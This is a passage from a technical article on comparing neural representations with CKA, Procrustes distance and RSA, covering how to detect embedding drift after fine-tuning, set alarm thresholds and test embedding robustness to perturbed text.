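Real representations often have such a dominant direction. When *Geometric Stability* removed only the leading principal component, CKA with the original representation fell to 0.27. By the formula above, the other components together would have held about 7% of the squared variance.

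This weighting helps if the small directions contain only noise, but it hurts if a probe uses one of them. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has the opposite bias because it weights all directions equally. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) only partly corrects this.

### A test with BERT models

Ding and colleagues tested whether these differences matter in practice. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They compared CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, mostly on versions of the language model BERT.

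One test of specificity compared pairs of BERT models trained from different random seeds. Such models perform similarly, so the same layer in both should be more alike than two distant layers of one model. By PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of the first. CKA did much better and distinguished layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance separated layers only when they were four or five apart.

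To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from the 768-dimensional last layer of BERT one after another, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a probe to tell positive from negative movie reviews. The probe's accuracy was 80% with nothing deleted, and guessing would give 50%. For each measure, they set the threshold for a large distance at the average distance between two models trained from different seeds. The table gives the point at which each measure passed its threshold.

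| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

At 97%, only about 23 components were left. The measures are in the order expected from their weights, since CKA gives the small components the least weight and PWCCA gives them the most.

The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Models trained from different seeds usually differ far more than a model and its lightly fine-tuned copy. A team monitoring fine-tuning would therefore use a much lower threshold, and CKA would cross it long before 97% of the components were removed. The result shows that CKA is insensitive to small components relative to the variation between seeds, not that it can't detect drift.

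Ding and colleagues then replaced the single threshold with rank correlations. In each collection of representations, they used the most accurate one as the reference. They measured how far every other representation was from the reference and how much its accuracy differed, then correlated the two. A high correlation means that representations further from the reference tend to differ more from it in accuracy.

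| Representations compared | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds × 12 layers | Question-answering probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| 10 seeds × 12 layers | Movie-review probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| 10 seeds × 14 degrees of deletion | Movie-review probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| 100 fine-tuning runs from one BERT | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
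| 10 pretraining × 10 fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| 10 pretraining × 10 fine-tuning seeds | Number test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The main reason to use Procrustes distance by default is that it is never the worst of the three measures by a wide margin. The row with 100 fine-tuning runs most closely resembles drift, because all those models started from the same weights. They performed about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on difficult ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances were computed only from ordinary sentences, yet they contained some information about failures on the difficult ones.

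The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. In the last layer of these fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.465 for Procrustes distance and 0.192 for CKA. In layers 6 and 7, both correlations were between 0.62 and 0.66, with CKA slightly higher. All the measures did poorly on the antonym and number tests, and the correlations were about 0.06 for image classifiers tested with corrupted pictures. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well on unusual inputs.

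### A larger benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) used six tests to compare 24 similarity measures in *ReSi*, covering 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two tests correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three use groups of models trained in known different ways, such as on correct or random labels, and check whether models from the same group score as more similar than models from different groups. The last checks whether layers score as less similar the further apart they are.

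No measure did best for every type of model. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph models. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, and RSA did not stand out. The best measure for vision models was the Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbors, which few researchers use. It finds each input's k nearest neighbors in both models and divides the number of shared neighbors by the number that appear in either list. If k is 10 and eight neighbors are the same, the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

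The table gives results for BERT on movie reviews. The random-label and shortcut columns show the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the measure separates the groups perfectly. The other columns show rank correlations.

| Measure | Differences in predictions | Random labels | Shortcuts in the training data | Order of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes, unit norm | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
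| Procrustes, not rescaled | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the researchers scaled each matrix to unit norm. Without scaling, the distance was much better at recognizing models trained on random labels, which suggests that this training changed the size of the vectors. But for the graph model GraphSAGE, scaling raised the correlation with differences in predictions from −0.18 to 0.63. Recording the ratio of the norms separately, as recommended earlier, avoids having to choose between the two versions.

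*From Layers to Networks* (2026) reuses the benchmark to test a new family of measures and also describes performance as "very task-dependent". The rankings are only a rough guide for drift. The tests that use predictions compare models that differ only in their training seed, and all the tests except the one on layer order use the final hidden layer. Lin and Sun tested how well several measures track the loss of quantized and fine-tuned language models. Their comparison is closer to the problem of drift and is covered in the later discussion of loss.

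### The claim that Procrustes distance gives false alarms

The most direct study of drift alarms, *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026), reaches a conclusion that would count against Procrustes distance. Raju compared 23 pairs of language models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Twenty-two pairs consist of a base model and its instruction-tuned or chat version, and the other consists of Pythia-1B and a version trained on deduplicated data. Raju ran four sets of 50 prompts through each model and averaged the final layer's vectors over tokens. The average drift was 25.1% by RSA, which the paper calls Shesha, and 12.9% by CKA.

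Raju also damaged single models by controlled amounts, using random noise, rounding of the weights to 8 or 4 bits, or random LoRA corrections of increasing rank and size. To compare false alarms, he counted how often each measure showed drift above 5% in the LoRA cases where accuracy fell by less than 1%. Procrustes distance did so in 44% of these cases, compared with 7.3% for RSA and CKA. A figure in the same paper gives 38.7% for Procrustes distance and 6.5% for RSA. Both pairs of percentages are consistent with 48 false alarms for Procrustes distance and 8 for RSA, out of 109 cases in the text and 124 in the figure.

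He attributes this to small changes in many low-variance directions adding up in the Frobenius norm. He recommends RSA for routine monitoring, and Procrustes distance only where false alarms are acceptable.

### How each measure grows with the size of a change

A shared threshold of 5% doesn't make sense because the measures use different scales. If two matrices of unit norm differ by a small change of size e that no rotation can undo, their Procrustes distance is about e. CKA is the cosine of an angle between kernel matrices that is proportional to e. For a small angle φ, cos φ is about 1 − φ²/2, so 1 − CKA grows as e². Halving the change therefore halves the Procrustes distance but divides 1 − CKA by four. If s is the Procrustes similarity, 1 − s also grows as e², because the squared distance at unit norm is 2(1 − s).

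Suppose all directions have equal variance, there are many more inputs than dimensions, and the variant adds independent noise to every entry of the base matrix. Let e be the noise's Frobenius norm divided by the base matrix's. Then Procrustes similarity is 1/√(1 + e²), and CKA is 1/(1 + e²).

| Noise, e | Procrustes distance | 1 − Procrustes similarity | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
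| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 |
| 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 0.378 | 0.072 | 0.138 |

With an alarm threshold of 5%, Procrustes distance triggers the alarm at a noise ratio of 0.05, 1 − CKA at 0.23, and 1 − Procrustes similarity at 0.33. Procrustes distance triggers at less than a sixth of the noise required for 1 − Procrustes similarity, but the two measures contain exactly the same information, so neither can better distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

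Raju's own tables show the same pattern. These are averages over 26 sentence-embedding models with added noise:

| Noise level | Procrustes drift | CKA drift | RSA drift | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0% |
| 0.04 | 0.061 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.315 | 0.171 | 0.208 | 2.8% |

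Increasing e from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the Procrustes figure and more than quadruples the RSA and CKA figures. Raju describes his Procrustes score as one minus a similarity, which should grow as e², but the Procrustes figures grow as e, so they seem to come from an unsquared distance. Quantization gives a similar result: going from 8-bit to 4-bit rounding tripled drift by RSA and CKA but multiplied Procrustes drift by 1.8, close to the square root of 3.

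At a threshold of 5%, the Procrustes alarm starts at a noise level of 0.04 and the RSA alarm at 0.10. Raising the Procrustes threshold to 15% would make both alarms start at 0.10 and remove the difference in false alarms on these averages.

Raju's most striking comparison has the same explanation. For the smallest LoRA corrections, Procrustes drift was 1.50% and RSA drift was 0.04%, which he calls a 37-fold inflation. If the 1.50% is an unsquared distance at unit norm, one minus the similarity is half its square, or about 0.01%, which is less than the RSA figure.

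### Detection at matched false-alarm rates

A fairer comparison sets a separate threshold for each measure, as Ding and colleagues did, or uses no threshold at all. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful change gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring or rescaling them has no effect. On Raju's LoRA tests, the AUC was 0.990 for RSA, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA. All three also had nearly the same rank correlation with lost accuracy, between 0.92 and 0.94 for the embedding models.

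When Raju set the thresholds to give 5% false alarms, RSA detected 90.2% of harmful changes and Procrustes distance detected 85.4%. These percentages fit 37 and 35 detections out of 41, a difference of two. RSA may have a small advantage, but the sixfold difference in false alarms comes mostly from using the same threshold for both measures. A shared threshold also mostly explains why RSA seems to warn earlier than CKA. With the threshold at 5%, RSA warned earlier in 19 of the 26 embedding models, but its score is larger than 1 − CKA at the same noise level.

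Raju's explanation is still partly correct, in that CKA does discount noise in low-variance directions. If the noise is small and spread evenly over all d directions, and n is large, the ratio of 1 − CKA to 1 − Procrustes similarity is about 2P/d, where P is the participation ratio. When all variances are equal, P equals d and the ratio is 2, as in the table of calculated values. With d = 4,096 and P = 40, the ratio is about 0.02, so CKA discounts the noise by a factor of about fifty. In Raju's tests, this discount made almost no difference to detection.

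The number of false alarms also depends on which changes count as harmless. Raju judged harm by accuracy on one task, and trained a new classifier on the vectors instead of keeping an old one. A change can leave that accuracy intact and still break a stored search index or a frozen probe. Some of the alarms he counts as false might be useful to a team that relies on either.

### The Shesha score and the drift score

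The name Shesha refers to two different calculations. *Geometric Stability*, also by Raju, defines it for a single representation. This version splits the d coordinates at random into two halves, uses each half to compute the cosine distances between inputs, and takes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The score is the average correlation over 30 random splits. A score near 1 means that the two halves give almost the same arrangement of inputs.

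This split score depends on the choice of axes. Rotating a representation onto its own principal directions lowered the score from 0.903 to nearly zero, even though CKA between the original and rotated versions was 1.

The drift score in *The Geometric Canary* is one minus the rank correlation between the base model's cosine distances and the variant's. It uses all coordinates without splitting them, which makes it ordinary RSA. A rotation can change the split score, but *Geometric Stability* points out that it leaves the full set of cosine distances unchanged. The drift score therefore can't detect a rotation that breaks a frozen probe. Raju says Shesha is sensitive because a rotation can change it, but that can't account for the drift results. Comparing the split scores of two models wouldn't help much either, since two unrelated representations can have the same score.

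The results for the 23 pairs are hard to interpret. With 50 prompts per set, the sample-size bias described earlier lowers the Procrustes drift scores, whereas Raju's version of CKA corrects for this bias. Raju also applied a chat template wherever a model's software supplied one, so if only the chat version of a pair had a template, the two models received different text.

The third problem is a jump in the Procrustes figures. Procrustes drift is lower than CKA drift in the 11 smallest pairs and higher in the 12 largest. From Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-1.5B, CKA drift rises from 4.9% to 5.0%, while Procrustes drift rises from 2.9% to 22.3%. A switch from a squared to an unsquared formula could produce a jump like this, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine the cause.

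### Matching the measure to the use

The measures detect damage about equally well in these tests, so it makes more sense to choose one based on the tool that depends on the vectors than on a benchmark ranking.

- For a frozen probe or anything else that uses the old coordinates, the unrotated comparison is the natural choice, as explained earlier.
- For a probe that the team will retrain, Procrustes distance is a sensible default. It gives low-variance directions more weight than CKA does and less than CCA does.
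- For a search service that embeds both its documents and its queries with the new model, the Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbors is close to what users see, namely which documents come up together.
- For a quick comparison of many layers, CKA is convenient because it needs no singular value decomposition. With fewer inputs than dimensions, the debiased version is safer.

### Measuring the noise floor

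The noise floor is the distance measured when nothing that matters has changed. To find it, a team needs harmless variants, which are changed versions of the model that the team has good reason to accept.

Running the same model twice on the same inputs gives a distance close to zero. This is a useful software check, but it sets the floor too low, since every real update would exceed it. Retraining from another seed, the baseline that Ding and colleagues used, sets the floor much too high for fine-tuning. Better candidates are repeated runs of a fine-tuning recipe the team already trusts, with the data in a different order each time, or quantized versions and past releases that passed every test. The harmless variants should resemble the updates being monitored, because a floor measured from 8-bit rounding is a poor estimate of the normal effect of fine-tuning on new data.

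The team has to measure the floor with the same inputs, layer, pooling rule, template, scaling and formula that it will use later. Changing any of these moves the floor, so the team has to measure it again.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose there are m harmless variants, and the next harmless update is like another draw from the same source. Each of the m + 1 distances is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability 1/(m + 1). More generally, it exceeds the k-th largest of the m distances with probability k/(m + 1). A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate therefore needs at least 19 harmless variants, and one with a 1% rate needs at least 99.

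With 99 harmless variants, setting the threshold at the fifth-largest distance gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The 8 degrees in the opening example would set off the alarm if that threshold were a Procrustes angle of 6 degrees, but not if it were 12. The same rule gives a separate threshold for 1 − CKA or any other measure, whether the measure grows as e or as e².

The 5% rate is an average over possible sets of harmless variants, and a small set can give a poor threshold by chance. With 19 variants and the largest distance as the threshold, the actual false-alarm rate has a 14% chance of being above 10%. With 99 variants and the fifth-largest distance, that chance is about 2.5%.

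Watching many layers increases false alarms. If 32 layers each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 81% of harmless updates would trigger at least one. Neighboring layers move together, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. One solution is to divide each layer's distance by that layer's typical distance among the harmless variants, keep only the largest ratio for each variant, and set a single threshold for that ratio. The same problem and solution apply when a team watches several measures or several sets of inputs.

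The right false-alarm rate depends on how often updates are harmful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 updates are harmful and the alarm detects 90% of them, or 45. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also goes off for about 48 of the 950 harmless updates, so roughly half of all alarms are false. Lowering the rate to 1% would reduce the false alarms to about 10, but this requires a higher threshold, which would also miss more of the harmful updates.

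### Confirming the alarm on known damage

A threshold set from harmless variants controls false alarms, but it doesn't indicate how much damage the alarm will miss. The team can estimate this by damaging copies of the model on purpose and recording how many exceed the threshold.

1. Create damage of several kinds and sizes. Deleting principal components tests sensitivity to small directions, as in the BERT experiment. Random LoRA corrections and fine-tuning on unsuitable data are closer to what goes wrong in practice. Random noise is the easiest to produce but probably the least realistic, because it spreads over all directions equally.
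2. For each damaged copy, measure the loss that matters, such as the accuracy of the frozen probe or the number of search results that change. Include some inputs unlike the training data, since the fine-tuned BERT models that looked equal on ordinary sentences were very different on difficult ones.
3. Plot the share of copies that set off the alarm against the size of the loss, with a separate curve for each kind of damage. The curve shows the smallest loss that the alarm detects reliably.
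4. If that loss is too large to accept, try more inputs, another layer or another measure before lowering the threshold, because a lower threshold also brings more false alarms.
5. Test the final choice on harmless and damaged copies that played no part in making it. With three measures and 32 layers there are 96 combinations, and the best of them on one set of copies will look better than it is.

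## Testing whether embeddings withstand changed inputs

A test of embedding robustness keeps the model fixed and changes its inputs. The engineer embeds a set of clean texts and a perturbed copy of each, then stacks the clean vectors into a matrix X and the perturbed vectors into a matrix Y, in the same order. If row 17 of X is the embedding of a question about tax law, row 17 of Y is the embedding of the same question with typing errors, different wording or scrambled word order. Both matrices come from the same layer of the same network, so their coordinates have the same meaning, and the difference between matching rows shows how the perturbation moved that text's embedding.

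### Building the perturbed set

The most useful perturbations resemble what users type. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that generates many of these, including rewording, formal or legal style, simpler language, typing errors, and translation into another language and back. The paper warns that free paraphrasing can also improve a model's accuracy. A change in task score after paraphrasing may therefore result from clearer text rather than the model's sensitivity to wording.

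Generated paraphrases need checking because some change the meaning. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, used the language model GPT-4o to write variations of social-media claims and again to reject invalid ones. In a human evaluation, every variation that passed the check was valid, but the check rejected 44% of the valid ones. A filter this strict may leave mostly easy cases, and the hard cases matter. For question answering, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that paraphrases that led a model to a wrong answer tended to be slightly longer and syntactically more complex than those that didn't, although length alone did not separate the two groups.

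Each text should contribute one row to the embedding matrix, because the clean and perturbed versions usually have different numbers of tokens and their tokens can't be paired. If pooling keeps only the last token, adding a full stop also changes which token the row comes from.

A reference level is useful here too, and human paraphrases provide one. *Inspecting the Representation Manifold of Differentially-Private Text* (2025) measures how much representations change between sentences and their human paraphrases, and treats automatic rewriting as abnormal if it changes representations far more. Adding random noise directly to the vectors, as in the earlier tests of drift measures, is easier but doesn't show how the model handles real text.

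### Why a fitted rotation can mislead

Fitting a rotation between two models' embeddings removes an arbitrary difference in coordinates. Clean and perturbed inputs to the same model already produce vectors in the same coordinates, so a rotation fitted between them removes movement that is still present in the vectors a search index or probe uses.

Suppose inputs A, B, C and D have clean vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The table shows three perturbations with the same total movement. A search fails if the clean vector nearest to an input's perturbed vector belongs to a different input. The unrotated residual uses the vectors as they are, while the fitted residual first subtracts each set's mean and then applies the best orthogonal map.

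| Perturbation | Unrotated squared residual | Fitted squared residual | Movement of A, B, C, D | Distance between averages | Failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four shift by (1.2, 0) | 5.76 | 0 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 3 of 4 |
| All four rotate by 73.7° | 5.76 | 0 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Only A moves, to (1, 2.4) | 5.76 | 2.99 | 2.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1 of 4 |

The fitted residual ranks the perturbations in the wrong order for a search service. It is zero for the shift and the rotation, which ruin most searches, and largest for the change that affects only one search.

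Centering removes the shared part of the movement. If δᵢ is the movement of input i and δ̄ is the average movement, then

Σ‖δᵢ‖² = n‖δ̄‖² + Σ‖δᵢ − δ̄‖².

Subtracting each set's own average removes the first term on the right. In the third row of the table, this reduces the value from 5.76 to 4.32, and the rotation then reduces it to 2.99. If centering is necessary, for instance because the classifier expects centered vectors, the clean average should be subtracted from both sets.

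A fitted rotation can hide a shift shared by every input, even when the vectors are left uncentered. Suppose every clean vector has the form (10, 0, p, q), where p and q vary between inputs, and the matching perturbed vector is (8, 6, p, q). The perturbation moves each vector by 6.3, but rotating the perturbed vectors by 36.9 degrees in the plane of the first two axes returns them all to their clean positions, so the fitted residual is zero.

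Large shared shifts also occur in practice. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studies the text encoder of a model that matches images with captions. Putting "not" before a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, and the movements for different concepts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.62. For many movements of equal length, this average equals the share of squared movement common to all of them. Centering each set of embeddings separately would therefore remove about 62% of the squared movement and make a typical movement of 31% look like 19%.

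*LAG-XAI* (Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues, 2026) fits one linear map plus a shift from the Sentence-BERT embeddings of sentences to those of their paraphrases, using pairs from Twitter. It reports a rotation of about 28 degrees with almost no stretching. Using each pair's fit to the map to detect true paraphrases gave an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for a nonlinear baseline. If paraphrasing rotates the vectors like this, a Procrustes fit would remove most of the change, but a search service that doesn't know which queries are paraphrases can't apply the inverse rotation. A fitted angle is also weak evidence of a real rotation, because a map in hundreds of dimensions partly fits chance patterns.

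The fitted residual is still worth reporting next to the unrotated one. If the unrotated residual is large and the fitted one is small on held-out inputs, the perturbation moves all the embeddings in a similar way. A team could then correct the shift whenever it can recognize the perturbed inputs, for example when they all come from one scanner. If both residuals are large, the perturbation has rearranged the embeddings relative to one another, and no single correction will help.

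### The distribution of movement

The report should also include the distribution of per-input movement, because neither residual shows whether all inputs moved a little or a few moved far. The median, 95th percentile and maximum are usually enough, along with the texts that moved furthest. It is best to compute movement before fitting any map, because a least-squares fit spreads one input's change over the others.

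A movement is easier to interpret relative to the spacing of the clean vectors. If an input's vector moves by less than half the distance from its clean position to the nearest other clean vector, the triangle inequality guarantees that its own clean vector is still the closest. In the square, neighboring corners are 1.41 apart, so a movement below 0.71 can't cause a failed search. A larger movement may cause one, depending on its direction. Ranking unit-length vectors by distance or by cosine gives the same order, so the rule also applies to cosine search on such vectors.

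*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) compares the top search results for a clean query with those for a perturbed version. Even adding a full stop to a query changed some of the results. The paper also divides the instability of the ranking by how far the query's embedding moved, which separates models whose embeddings move a lot from models whose rankings change after a small movement.

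In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), language models answered questions using documents from a search system. Typing errors and ambiguous rewording in the queries often reduced performance more than redundant text did, and changes in embedding similarity could not fully explain the difference.

### How sentence embeddings respond to surface noise

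*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) tested nine sentence-embedding models by correlating the cosine similarity of sentence pairs with human ratings. The models kept 87% to 89% of their original correlation when 10% of the words were dropped, but only 51% to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced with random ones.

They attribute most of the difference to tokenization, the step that splits text into tokens. Removing a word deletes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, but one wrong letter can break a familiar word into several unrelated pieces. In a separate experiment, they trained four models with the same recipe, including one that takes single characters as input. That model kept 70% of its score under 10% character noise, compared with 49% to 55% for the three that use larger pieces.

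The two noise levels are less comparable than they look, because replacing each character with probability 10% damages about 41% of five-letter words, while word noise drops only one word in ten. But when the token sequence changed by the same amount, word edits moved the vectors about three times as far as character edits. Tao and colleagues did not test paraphrases.

The study by Magomere and colleagues covers a wider range of edits and measures how well embedding models find an existing fact-check for a claim that users have altered. The table shows the percentage-point change in mean average precision, which is higher when the right fact-check is nearer the top of the results. BM25 is a keyword search that uses no embeddings.

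| Model | All capitals | Many typing errors | One negation | Heavy rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-distilroberta-v1 | −35.4 | −13.9 | +1.8 | +5.3 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.0 | −8.4 | +0.2 | +1.8 |
| sentence-t5-base | −15.8 | −7.1 | −21.4 | +2.0 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1.2 | +0.7 |
| BM25 | 0.0 | −15.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

A single robustness score would hide most of these differences. all-distilroberta-v1 handles negation well but fails on capitalization, which doesn't affect all-mpnet-base-v2. The embeddings from SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is built on a large language model and costs more to run, hardly change under any of these edits. Heavy rewriting slightly improved retrieval for all four embedding models, consistent with the warning in *perturber*.

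Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, report much worse results for five commercial models, but their definition of robustness is questionable. They compared long documents with three other texts: a copy with surface damage, such as every tenth character deleted; a summary; and a copy with altered content, such as shuffled words or sentences. They count a model as robust if it rates the damaged copy as most similar to the original and the altered copy as least similar. The models scored between 0.011 and 0.319 on a scale from 0 to 1.

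A search service would probably want a document with shuffled sentences to stay closer to the original than a short summary does, since shuffling preserves nearly all the information. A count of character edits scored 0.333, higher than all five models, which also suggests that the test measures something other than understanding. The main text describes the score as a count of documents that satisfy the whole ordering, while the appendix describes it as an average of three pairwise comparisons. Many individual results are almost exactly one third, which fits the appendix better and would mean that one comparison nearly always succeeded and the other two nearly always failed.

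### Wanted and unwanted movement

Robustness alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gave every text the same vector would be perfectly robust. Usually, paraphrases should stay close to the original and negations should move away, but the right behavior depends on the task. In the fact-checking study, "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu" should still retrieve the fact-check of the opposite claim, so the 21-point loss for sentence-t5-base is a failure. The same sensitivity to negation would help a tool that checks whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning.

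Simply comparing the average movement of paraphrases and negations is misleading, because negating a sentence usually changes one or two words while paraphrasing it may change nearly all of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separates meaning from wording by giving each original text four kinds of variant. For "Do not restart the server during a backup", they might be:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
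|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Don't restart the server during a backup | Leave the machine running while files are copying |
| Opposite meaning | Do restart the server during a backup | Reboot the machine while files are copying |

Variants can be compared fairly only within a column, where the amount of rewording is about the same. The AUC is then the probability that a variant with the opposite meaning has moved further than one with the same meaning, and 0.5 is chance level.

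Frias applied this design to nine configurations of embedding models. Reversals in similar wording moved the embedding less than restatements in different wording in all 180 cases, which made the models appear insensitive to negation. When the wording was matched, reversals moved the embedding further than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 depending on the model and task. Some models therefore distinguish opposite meanings, but rewording has a larger effect on the vectors. The evidence is limited because each of the two tasks had only 10 pairs per cell and there was a single annotator.

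The same study examined a deployed guard that does not account for this problem. The guard was supposed to raise an alarm when the cosine between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60, but it missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning because their cosines were all above 0.83. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.96. A better threshold would not have helped much. Even when Frias tuned it on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless edits) was at most 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50. Frias also used the texts with four kinds of variant to fit a rule that accounts for word overlap. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on the first of the guard's two test sets, but only 0.53 on the second, which came from a separate writing session.

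Ready-made test sets can supply the harder cases. *Sentence Smith* (2025) converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes one part of the graph, and generates a new sentence with nearly the same wording. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses the NevIR retrieval benchmark, in which two contrasting queries each have one relevant document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

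### Movement inside the subspace a task uses

Total movement includes directions that a particular tool never reads. To exclude them, let T be a d by k matrix whose perpendicular, unit-length columns span the directions the task uses. The task-subspace share of movement is

Σ‖Tᵀδᵢ‖² / Σ‖δᵢ‖².

The choice of T depends on the tool:

- For a linear probe with two classes, T is the weight vector divided by its length.
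- For a linear probe with c classes, subtract the average weight vector from each class's weight vector and take an orthonormal basis of the results. This gives at most c − 1 directions, because adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change which class wins.
- For a compressed search index, T contains the directions that the index stores.

For example, suppose a two-class probe checks whether an instruction permits an action. Typing errors move the instruction's embedding by 5 units, with 4% of the squared movement along the probe's direction, and a negation moves it by 2 units, with 36% along that direction. The movement along the probe's direction is therefore 5 × √0.04 = 1 unit for the typing errors and 2 × √0.36 = 1.2 units for the negation. If the clean embedding lies 1.1 units from the decision boundary, the negation can change the label but the typing errors can't.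 This is the desired result, since only the negation changes the instruction's meaning, but someone comparing total movement would have expected the typing errors to be more likely to change the label.

A good reference value for the share is the share for differences between random pairs of clean inputs, which equals the fraction of the clean variance that lies in the subspace. This is better than k/d, the share expected if movement were spread evenly over all dimensions, because real movement is rarely even. A share well above the clean-pair value means that the movement caused by the perturbation is more concentrated in the task's directions than ordinary differences between texts are. The absolute movement inside the subspace should be reported too, because a large share of a tiny movement is harmless.

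In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, the direction in which "not" moved the text embeddings also helped separate images without the named concept from images with it (AUC 0.70). So a small set of directions can contain information about negation even when negation barely changes the overall cosine similarity.

A probe's weights can be unreliable along directions in which its training inputs hardly varied. If typing errors move the vectors along such a direction, the share may depend mostly on chance details of the probe's training. A simple check is to retrain the probe on a different half of the data and recompute the share.

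### Agreement between models on perturbed text

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) uses similar perturbations to compare 16 language models with each other, rather than to compare clean and perturbed inputs within one model. For each pair of models, Wu and Khosla gave one model 750 intact sentences and the other either the same sentences or altered versions, then measured how well the two models' representations agreed.

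| Input to the second model | Agreement by RSA |
|---|---|
| Intact sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| The same words in random order | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.21 |

Scrambling lowered agreement less under Procrustes than under RSA, though the conditions ranked in the same order under both. The Procrustes score here is a correlation between one model's vectors and the other's after mapping, so equal drops on the two scales need not mean equal changes. The smaller drop therefore doesn't show that Procrustes distance is the more robust measure, or that scrambling does less damage than the RSA scores suggest.

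RSA uses only distances between different sentences, so the scores also don't measure how far a sentence's embedding moves when the sentence is scrambled. Agreement between the models was only 0.47 before any perturbation.

The study is still useful for choosing perturbations and layers. Edits such as changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" lowered agreement from 0.43 to 0.18, while swapping who did what to whom barely changed it. In the first layer, scrambled sentences agreed with the intact ones more than paraphrases did, but this reversed within the early layers. A robustness test at an early layer may therefore mostly measure which words are present.

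Wu and Khosla fitted the Procrustes map on intact sentences and kept it fixed for the altered ones, which prevents the map from compensating for the perturbation. Within a single model, the best map from the intact vectors to themselves is the identity, so the procedure is equivalent to comparing the vectors without rotation.

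## Relating a measured shift to loss and behaviour

The harm from a shift in a set of vectors depends on the component that uses them, so the distance between the old and new sets doesn't measure it. For example, a frozen probe's score changes only when a vector moves along the probe's weight vector, as the earlier comparison of typing errors with a negation showed. If fine-tuning moves every vector by 2 units and the weight vector has length 1, each score can change by anything from −2 to 2. We can therefore use the distance to put a limit on the harm only if we know the length of the weight vector.

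Researchers have derived such limits for newly trained linear decoders, for classifiers built on word embeddings, and for the output layer of a language model. Correlations between distance and lost accuracy, such as those in Raju's experiments, are also useful, but they describe only the models tested.

### What newly trained decoders recover

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams train a linear decoder on each of two representations and measure how much the decoders' outputs differ. They prove that Procrustes distance gives upper and lower bounds on this difference.

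Let X and Y be centered activation matrices for the same n inputs, and let z be a target with one number per input, such as the length of each text. The decoder for X uses the weights w that maximize

zᵀXw/n − wᵀG_X w/2.

The first term is large when the outputs agree with the target. The second penalizes large weights, in a way that depends on the choice of the d by d matrix G_X. If G_X is the covariance matrix of X plus a multiple of the identity, the result is ridge regression, the standard least-squares fit with a penalty on squared weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = G_X⁻¹Xᵀz/n, so the decoder's outputs are

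Xw = K_X z, where K_X = XG_X⁻¹Xᵀ/n.

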